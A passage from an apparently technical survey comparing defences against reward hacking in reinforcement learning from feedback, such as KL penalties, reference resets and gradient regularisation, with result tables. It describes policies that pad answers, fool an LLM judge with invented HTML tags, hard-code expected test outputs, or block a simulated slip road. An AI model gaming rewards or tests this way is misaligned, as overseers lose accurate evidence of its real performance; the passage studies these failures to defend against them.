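which is the best policy for a fixed penalty with coefficient $\beta/k$. In the two-answer example with $\beta$ at 0.5, the first stage raises the share of long answers from 20% to 65% and the second raises it to 93%. A single stage with $\beta$ at 0.25 also ends at 93%.

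Ackermann and colleagues plotted gold reward against KL from the initial policy. For a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, none of the fixed KL penalties they tried matched resetting the reference policy. They also tested a schedule that kept the original reference but lowered the penalty coefficient to $\beta/2$, $\beta/3$ and so on at the points where the other runs had a reset. The schedule did notably better than a fixed coefficient but still fell short of resets.

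The following table shows how often the gold model preferred each policy's summaries to the reference summaries in the data.

| Policy | Initial policy (%) | Fixed penalty (%) | With resets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8 | 62.2 | 78.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6 | 68.5 | 76.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4 | 54.1 | 70.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1 | 82.5 | 82.0 |

Three of the four models gained 8 to 16 points, and Qwen 1.5B gained nothing. Win rates alone don't control for KL, so the comparison at equal KL comes from the smaller Pythia model. Tuning effort was fairly even in that comparison, with six coefficients for the fixed penalty and five for resets.

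Ackermann and colleagues think resets help because they lead to *flat* optima, where small changes to the policy's weights barely change the proxy reward. They argue that a sharp peak in proxy reward is often an error, since true quality shouldn't change abruptly between similar responses. In each stage, the gradient's size jumped, then fell once the reward levelled off. As it fell, the optimum became flatter and the proxy became more accurate on the policy's current responses. They then penalised the gradient directly, which is a separate defence.

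### Extra training as an explanation

Ackermann and colleagues report that resets require many more gradient steps because each stage has to continue after the reward stops rising. The objection to mid-run policies therefore also applies here. If the fixed-penalty runs were further from convergence, the difference in training time could explain some of the gap.

Ackermann and colleagues compared a run with resets and a coefficient of 0.3 with a run that had a fixed coefficient of 0.06, roughly its theoretical equivalent after five stages. At 1,200 steps the proxy rewards were similar, as the theory predicts, but gold reward was significantly higher with resets. If under-training on the proxy fully explained the higher gold reward, the proxy rewards should have differed too.

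The second observation comes from varying the length of the stages while holding the total at 1,500 steps. Longer stages, and therefore fewer resets, gave more gold reward for a given KL, and total training time can't explain the difference. Policies may keep improving in some way after the proxy reward has levelled off. If they do, proxy reward is a poor guide to whether a run has converged, and Eisenstein and colleagues' frontiers could also be too low, even at points where the proxy reward had stopped rising.

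The choice of KL estimator may also explain part of the benefit of resets. Ackermann and colleagues add the KL penalty to the loss. If they estimate it with $k_3$, as GRPO usually does, its gradient is that of the swapped divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$. (In the earlier table of gradients, $k_3$ as a loss has the same values as the swapped divergence, 0.30 and 0.79.) A run with this penalty doesn't converge to the tilted policy, so $k$ stages at $\beta$ are no longer equivalent to one at $\beta/k$. With resets, each stage covers a shorter distance, over which the two divergences differ less, so resets may make the penalty behave more like the intended one. Repeating the sweep with $k_1$ in the reward would test this.

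### Does this contradict the 2022 result?

Gao and colleagues' result concerned only the strength of the KL penalty. Resets also change the reference model, so their success doesn't contradict that result. The weakening schedule is harder to reconcile with it, because the schedule changes only the penalty's coefficient. If the schedule keeps its advantage at equal KL, then the timing of the penalty affects which policy a run reaches, and gold reward depends on more than KL.

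The two experiments also differ in ways that could matter. Gao and colleagues used PPO and a single pair of policy and proxy. Ackermann and colleagues used a variant of GRPO and trained well beyond the point where the reward levelled off. In the 2022 runs, the penalty raised proxy reward at equal KL without changing gold reward, whereas resets raised gold reward and left proxy reward roughly where the theory predicted. A plot of proxy reward alone would not have shown either pattern.

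The 2022 result probably describes ordinary penalties in short runs rather than every use of KL in training. Tests of a new defence therefore need a stronger baseline. Beating one undefended run at equal KL is weak evidence if a longer run, a different coefficient or a few resets would have improved the baseline just as much.

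## Tests with judges, checkable answers and known rewards

A gold reward model can score any number of responses, so its scores are easy to plot against KL. Other tests of defences measure quality with a language-model judge, an answer key or a simulator whose true reward is known. These tests tend to compare runs on something other than KL, which matters more in some tests than in others.

### Equal length instead of equal KL

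*ODIN* plots a judge's verdicts against average response length. The judge, GPT-4, rates each policy's response alongside one from the initial policy, Vicuna-7B, in both orders. The win score is

$$50 + 100 \times \frac{\text{wins} - \text{losses}}{\text{prompts}},$$

so a policy no better than the initial one scores 50. The best win score at each length, across many runs, forms a frontier. Length is a useful axis because GPT-4 shares the reward models' bias toward long answers, so a policy that learns to pad can fool the training reward and the evaluation together.

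The defence is a reward model with two output heads. The sum of their scores has to predict human preferences, while extra loss terms push the length head's scores to correlate with response length and the quality head's scores not to. The policy then trains only on the quality head. On held-out pairs where people preferred the shorter response, an ordinary reward model was right 39.3% of the time. The quality head was right 45.4% of the time, which is still below chance, so some bias probably remains. Its overall accuracy was slightly lower than the ordinary model's, at 69.2% instead of 70.1%.

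Policies trained on the quality head had the higher frontier at every length from 210 tokens up, both with PPO and with ReMax, a simpler algorithm. This result is more convincing because the ordinary reward models were given a larger search, which included reward ceilings and length penalties. But the scores are noisy. With 300 prompts, the score of a policy that wins 40% of comparisons and loses 30% has a standard error of nearly 5 points, so the gain of about 2.5 points from a tighter PPO clip could easily be noise.

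Eight students also compared responses from policies that averaged about 220, 238 and 265 tokens per response. At all three lengths, they preferred the policies trained with the quality head to those trained with a length penalty, and the margin grew with length.

### What length captures that KL misses

Matching runs on KL doesn't remove a judge's bias. Suppose a judge adds one point to the win score for every 10 extra tokens, and two policies each have a KL divergence of 10 nats from the initial policy. The first is 8 points better in true quality than the initial policy and writes 20 more tokens, so its win score rises by 10. The second is 4 points better and writes 80 more tokens, so its win score rises by 12. The judge therefore scores the worse policy higher. Its bias would cancel if both policies wrote responses of the same length.

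Extra length can also add very little KL. Suppose the initial policy has the same small chance of ending its answer after every token, and averages 220 tokens. Halving that chance doubles the average length and adds only 0.31 nats. Real answers end at more predictable places, so doubling their length adds more KL than this, but a plot against KL will still not reliably show padding.

Matching on length controls only for length bias. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment, about half of the dialogue answers became lists, which can happen without any change in length. Length is also a poor measure of how far a policy has moved, since a policy that averages 220 tokens could be the initial one or one at a KL of 50 nats with a different hack. If a better answer needs more words, a comparison at equal length hides part of the improvement. An evaluator who records both KL and length can choose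 checkpoints at similar KL, then compare answers of similar length.

### Gradient regularisation with early stopping

After their work on reference resets, Ackermann and colleagues tested a defence with no KL penalty at all. *Gradient regularisation* penalises large gradients in order to steer training away from sharp peaks in the proxy reward. Each training step has three parts:

1. Compute the gradient $g_1$ of the training loss on a batch of responses.
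2. Shift the weights slightly, by $\varepsilon g_1$, and compute the gradient $g_2$ on the same responses.
3. Restore the weights and update them using $g_1 + \gamma\,(g_2 - g_1)/\varepsilon$, where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Some of the effect could come from slower training. Along a single direction in which the loss has constant curvature $h$, the combined gradient is $(1 + \gamma h)$ times the ordinary one. Because the loss falls as proxy reward rises, $h$ is negative when proxy reward is rising at an increasing rate, and the update shrinks. Ackermann and colleagues saw gradients grow as hacking began, which is when this slowdown would occur. A slowdown alone would not change the gold reward at each KL divergence.

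They first compared the method with others on AlpacaFarm, using Qwen 2.5 policies of three sizes. GPT-4.1 nano labelled the preference pairs for the proxy reward models. It also served as the gold measure, judging each policy's responses against reference answers. They stopped each run early based on its win rate during training.

| Method | Win rate, 0.5B (%) | Win rate, 1.5B (%) | Win rate, 3B (%) |
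|---|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | 12.8 | 20.6 | 26.3 |
| No regularisation | 12.8 | 21.7 | 44.2 |
| KL penalty | 16.9 | 27.6 | 52.8 |
| KL penalty with resets | 17.4 | 27.1 | 49.2 |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5 | 29.2 | 59.2 |

Ackermann and colleagues don't report KL for the gradient-regularised runs. Early stopping makes this less of a problem, since slowing a run down doesn't raise its peak, and gradient regularisation wasn't slow anyway. When they repeated the whole 1.5B experiment with three different initial policies and reward models, it reached its stopping point sooner than the KL penalty every time, in one case after 8.5 minutes instead of 41.1.

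It beat the KL penalty by 3.2, 1.6 and 1.7 points in those three repetitions. Resets did best in the third, with 42.4% against 40.2%. The 6.4-point lead at 3B is larger but comes from less tuning, with only two KL coefficients and one value of $\gamma$.

### The same problems with an answer key and with a judge

In another experiment, Ackermann and colleagues trained policies on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with two different rewards. One used an answer key to check correctness. The other used a small language model as a judge, which saw the correct answer and rated each response from 1 to 5. Both also gave points for formatting. Policies learned to fool the judge with excess brackets and invented HTML tags, but the answer key still gave their true accuracy:

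| Method | Key, 0.5B (%) | Key, 1.5B (%) | Judge, 0.5B (%) | Judge, 1.5B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No regularisation | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

The gap between the two rewards measures the harm from using a judge. For the larger policy, the gap is 71 points without regularisation, 17 with the KL penalty and 8 with gradient regularisation.

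Ackermann and colleagues did not match these runs on KL. They used one KL coefficient, 0.05, carried over from the preference experiments, and one value of $\gamma$, and tuned neither. Accuracy in the smaller unregularised run peaked early under the judge, so its 20.7% was probably measured well after the policy's best point. The 41.0% is therefore good evidence that gradient regularisation protects a run of fixed length, but it doesn't establish how much better the policy is than an unregularised one at the same KL. A different coefficient might also have raised accuracy with the KL penalty well above 24.2%.

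The accuracies set a minimum for the missing KL values, provided the evaluation sampled all the policies in the same way. A rise from 3.0% to 41.0% correct requires a KL of at least 0.78 nats, while a fall from 37.5% to 1.9% can occur with as little as 0.39. A policy could therefore in principle lose nearly all its accuracy at a lower KL than that rise requires.

Other results make it unlikely that regularisation only slows training. On MATH, a harder set of problems with rule-based rewards, Ackermann and colleagues report accuracy every 250 steps for five levels of difficulty. After 250 steps, the regularised and unregularised policies were within a percentage point of each other at every level. On the hardest problems, the unregularised policy's accuracy later fell from 15.2% to 14.3% at step 1,000, while the regularised policy's reached 16.2%. The regularised policy's best checkpoint was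 ahead at all five levels, by 0.5 to 2.8 points, though the unregularised run may have peaked between measurements.

They also found that, on Reddit summaries, strong gradient regularisation could make the proxy more accurate on the policy's responses than it had been on the initial policy's. They saw no such improvement with a KL penalty or resets. Moving more slowly along the ordinary training path wouldn't produce it either.

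### Why reasoning runs drop the penalty

With the answer key, the KL penalty lowered the smaller policy's accuracy by 8 points. This illustrates the main argument against using a KL penalty in reasoning training, which is that if the reward is reliable, the penalty mostly stops the policy from learning. Ackermann and colleagues note that the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 removed the penalty to let the policy move further, while the developers of Kimi K2 kept it for stability.

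A KL penalty takes away more reward when answers are long. Suppose a policy moves by 0.02 nats per token over a 2,000-token solution, or 40 nats in all. If the penalty applies to whole-response KL with a coefficient of 0.05, it subtracts 2 points, which was the full reward for a correct answer in the GSM8K runs. A penalty also requires scoring every training response with the initial policy.

Measuring KL takes much less compute, because only a few checkpoints need it. A run of 1,000 steps with 256 responses per step produces 256,000 responses. To measure KL across the whole run, one can draw 1,000 new responses at each of ten checkpoints and score them under both policies. This takes only 10,000 responses and doesn't change training.

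Whole-response KL can be too coarse for long answers. For example, a policy rewarded for writing code that passes a set of tests can either solve the problem or hard-code the outputs that the tests expect. Raising the share of hard-coded answers from one in a thousand to a half requires at least 2.8 nats. In a run already at 60 nats, mostly from changes in how the policy words its reasoning, the start of hacking could look like a sudden drop in quality at almost constant KL. Two runs matched at 60 nats might then differ only because one started hard-coding a little earlier. The comparison therefore needs several seeds, and plotting the rate of hard-coding against training steps as well as KL would show when each run started.

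The hack rate also needs to be reported alongside the rate of honest solutions. Suppose that at 60 nats an undefended policy honestly solves 50% of problems and hard-codes answers to 30%, while a defended one solves 35% and hard-codes 10%. The defence has cut hacking by two thirds, but it has also lowered the honest solve rate by 15 percentage points. Hidden tests that are never used in training can distinguish honest solutions from hard-coded ones. Without them, a policy that had learned very little could be mistaken for a safe one.

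### Simulators with a known reward

Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties in four simulated tasks and one chatbot task. In the traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed and the true reward was based on commuting time. The hacking policy parked a car on a motorway slip road, which kept traffic on the main road flowing but left the cars behind it waiting forever. In the insulin task, the proxy prioritised the cost of insulin over the patient's health.

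They trained policies with KL and chi-squared penalties over a range of coefficients, with five seeds for each. They applied each penalty either to the policy's choice of actions or to its occupancy measure, which also reflects the situations it reaches. They measured divergence from the base policy. The table gives the median true reward at the best coefficient, in thousands for traffic and insulin.

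| Task | Base policy | No penalty | Action KL | Action chi-squared | Occupancy KL | Occupancy chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 7.32 | 9.17 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – | – |

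(For occupancy KL in the tomato task, their summary gives 6.86, but their full results include 7.32 at a smaller coefficient.)

In the insulin task, the choice between penalizing actions and penalizing occupancy matters far more than the choice of divergence. Switching from actions to occupancy with KL gains 24.5, and then switching from KL to chi-squared gains another 1.3. No coefficient for either action penalty beat the base policy. Chi-squared did slightly worse than KL in the pandemic task when the penalty covered situations alone, reaching −10.68 compared with −10.24.

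These comparisons use each method's best coefficient and do not match runs on KL. A method can't win just by restraining the policy more, because the other methods could also use a stronger penalty. The search also tried more coefficients for KL than for chi-squared, with 13 or 14 per simulated task against 7. But choosing the best coefficient required the true reward, so the results show what each penalty can do with ideal tuning.

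In a task with many steps, an evaluator also has to choose which KL to plot. The action penalty averages small differences over time, and an average of 0.005 nats per step looks negligible but adds up to 5 nats over a 1,000-step episode. Whole-episode KL corresponds to whole-response KL, and the square-root bound on reward error applies to it. For a language model that uses tools, an evaluator can compute it by summing the log probability ratios of the model's own tokens. The probabilities of the tools' outputs cancel because a given action leads to the same distribution of outputs under either policy.

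### The chatbot sweep

The chatbot task is the closest to earlier experiments. It used the 1.4-billion-parameter policy from *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, a 70-million-parameter proxy and an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model. These are the median gold rewards at each coefficient:

| Coefficient | Chi-squared penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00008 | 9.20 | 8.80 |
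| 0.00025 | 14.05 | 9.48 |
| 0.0008 | 16.94 | 8.84 |
| 0.0025 | 16.84 | 14.22 |
| 0.008 | 16.71 | 12.73 |
| 0.025 | 16.59 | 16.81 |
| 0.08 | 16.43 | 16.52 |
| 0.25 | 16.22 | 16.33 |
| 0.8 | 16.13 | 16.25 |

The best results were close, at 16.94 and 16.81, but chi-squared beat the base policy's 16.37 at five coefficients, while KL did so at only two. Chi-squared would have been safer for someone who had to guess the coefficient. At the best coefficients, the five chi-squared runs won between 52.0% and 54.0% of comparisons with the base policy. The KL runs' win rates ranged from 11.9% to 53.8% because one run hacked the reward.

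However, the KL penalty in this test was unusual. Laidlaw and colleagues added the $k_3$ estimator to the loss, and its gradient is that of the swapped divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$, which hardly restrains rare hacks. A policy that behaves like the initial one half the time and hacks the other half has a swapped KL of at most $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats, however unlikely the hack was at the start. The gradient of their chi-squared term is the gradient of the same swapped KL plus half the gradient of chi-squared. The sweep therefore shows that adding chi-squared to a weak penalty helps, but it provides little evidence about the KL penalty that PPO usually subtracts from the reward.

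### If the base policy is poor

In the pandemic task, staying close to a poor base policy hurt performance. A policy trained on the true reward scored −2.65, while the best penalised policy scored −10.24.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* starts from this problem and uses benchmarks from the same family. It keeps the proxy and learns a correction to add to it. In each round, a policy trains on the corrected reward, and simulated people compare its behaviour with that of a reference policy. The loss keeps the correction near zero where the proxy already agrees with their preference. Otherwise, it favours lowering the reward for the rejected behaviour over raising it for the preferred one. In the traffic example, correcting the reward for blocking the slip road may be enough.

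The paper reports that correcting an existing reward matches or beats learning one from scratch, with substantially fewer preferences. Comparing methods by the number of preferences they use makes sense when human labels are the main expense. The corrected reward may also lead the policy far from the reference policy, which isn't a fault if the correction is right. Comparing the methods only at low KL could therefore miss most of the benefit.

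### Limiting KL does not repair a reward

In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) object more generally that keeping a policy near its starting point can suppress real improvements and avoids the deeper question of what the policy should be optimising. They are right up to a point, because a KL penalty doesn't correct any errors in the proxy.

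Their alternative treats the proxy as uncertain. They consider all rewards whose total difference from the proxy, added up over the possible responses to a prompt, is at most $\delta$. For each such reward, a policy's *regret* is the gap between its expected reward and that of the best policy for the same reward. Training tries to make the largest possible regret small, which for response probabilities $\pi_i$ and proxy rewards $r_i$ equals

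$$\delta + \max_i\,(r_i - \delta\pi_i) - \sum_i \pi_i r_i.$$

In the two-answer example, where the long answer earns 1 and the short one 0, let $\delta$ be 2. A policy that always gives the long answer has a regret of 1 if the short answer is really worth 2. Giving the long answer 75% of the time lowers the largest regret to 0.75, the lowest any policy can achieve. The calculation doesn't use the initial policy's probabilities.

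On the paper's benchmark, this method reached a peak gold reward of 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO. A more conventional robust method, which maximises the worst plausible reward instead of minimising regret, reached only 0.79. Because these figures are peaks, they are reasonable evidence for the method even without a comparison at equal KL.

The objection applies to *penalising* KL, though, not to measuring it. In the two-answer example, a policy that always gives the long answer has a KL of 1.61 nats, while the regret-based policy has a KL of only 0.70. So a defence with no KL penalty can still make the policy move less, and a comparison at equal KL removes this confound. Wang and colleagues themselves measure KL during training, to adjust $\delta$ as the policy drifts.

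### Choosing another axis

Each way of matching two runs suits a different question:

| Runs matched at | Question | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | How much of the apparent progress is real? | Defences can change the reward's scale, so both runs need scores from one common proxy |
| Task score | Which policy hacks less while doing equally useful work? | The better policy's extra ability goes unused |
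| Response length | Which policy writes better answers of a given size? | Many hacks leave length unchanged |
| Diversity | Which policy is better without becoming more repetitive? | The result depends on how one measures similarity |
| Compute | Which method gives the best policy for the money? | A fast run may be past its peak, and a slow one short of it |

When users want variety from an image generator, the two comparisons in *iADD* are useful because they show how much variety is lost in reaching a given reward, and how much reward can be gained without losing variety. KL can't replace either comparison, because policies with the same KL can differ in variety. Suppose an initial policy produces one image 20% of the time and 80 others 1% of the time each. A policy that always produces the common image has a KL divergence of $\ln 5 = 1.61$ nats from the initial policy, and so does a policy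 that chooses evenly among 20 of the rare ones.

A comparison at equal compute can favour a defence for reasons unrelated to its reward-KL curve. In the MATH runs, generating a batch of responses took 7.4 seconds, and gradient regularisation lengthened the policy update from 0.06 seconds to 0.15, which adds about 1% to the time per step. On GSM8K, Ackermann and colleagues got about the same accuracy from an 84-minute regularised run with a 1.5-billion-parameter judge as from an 88-minute unregularised run with a 4-billion-parameter judge. A developer choosing between those two setups needs to know the accuracy and time of each, and could reasonably ignore the KL.
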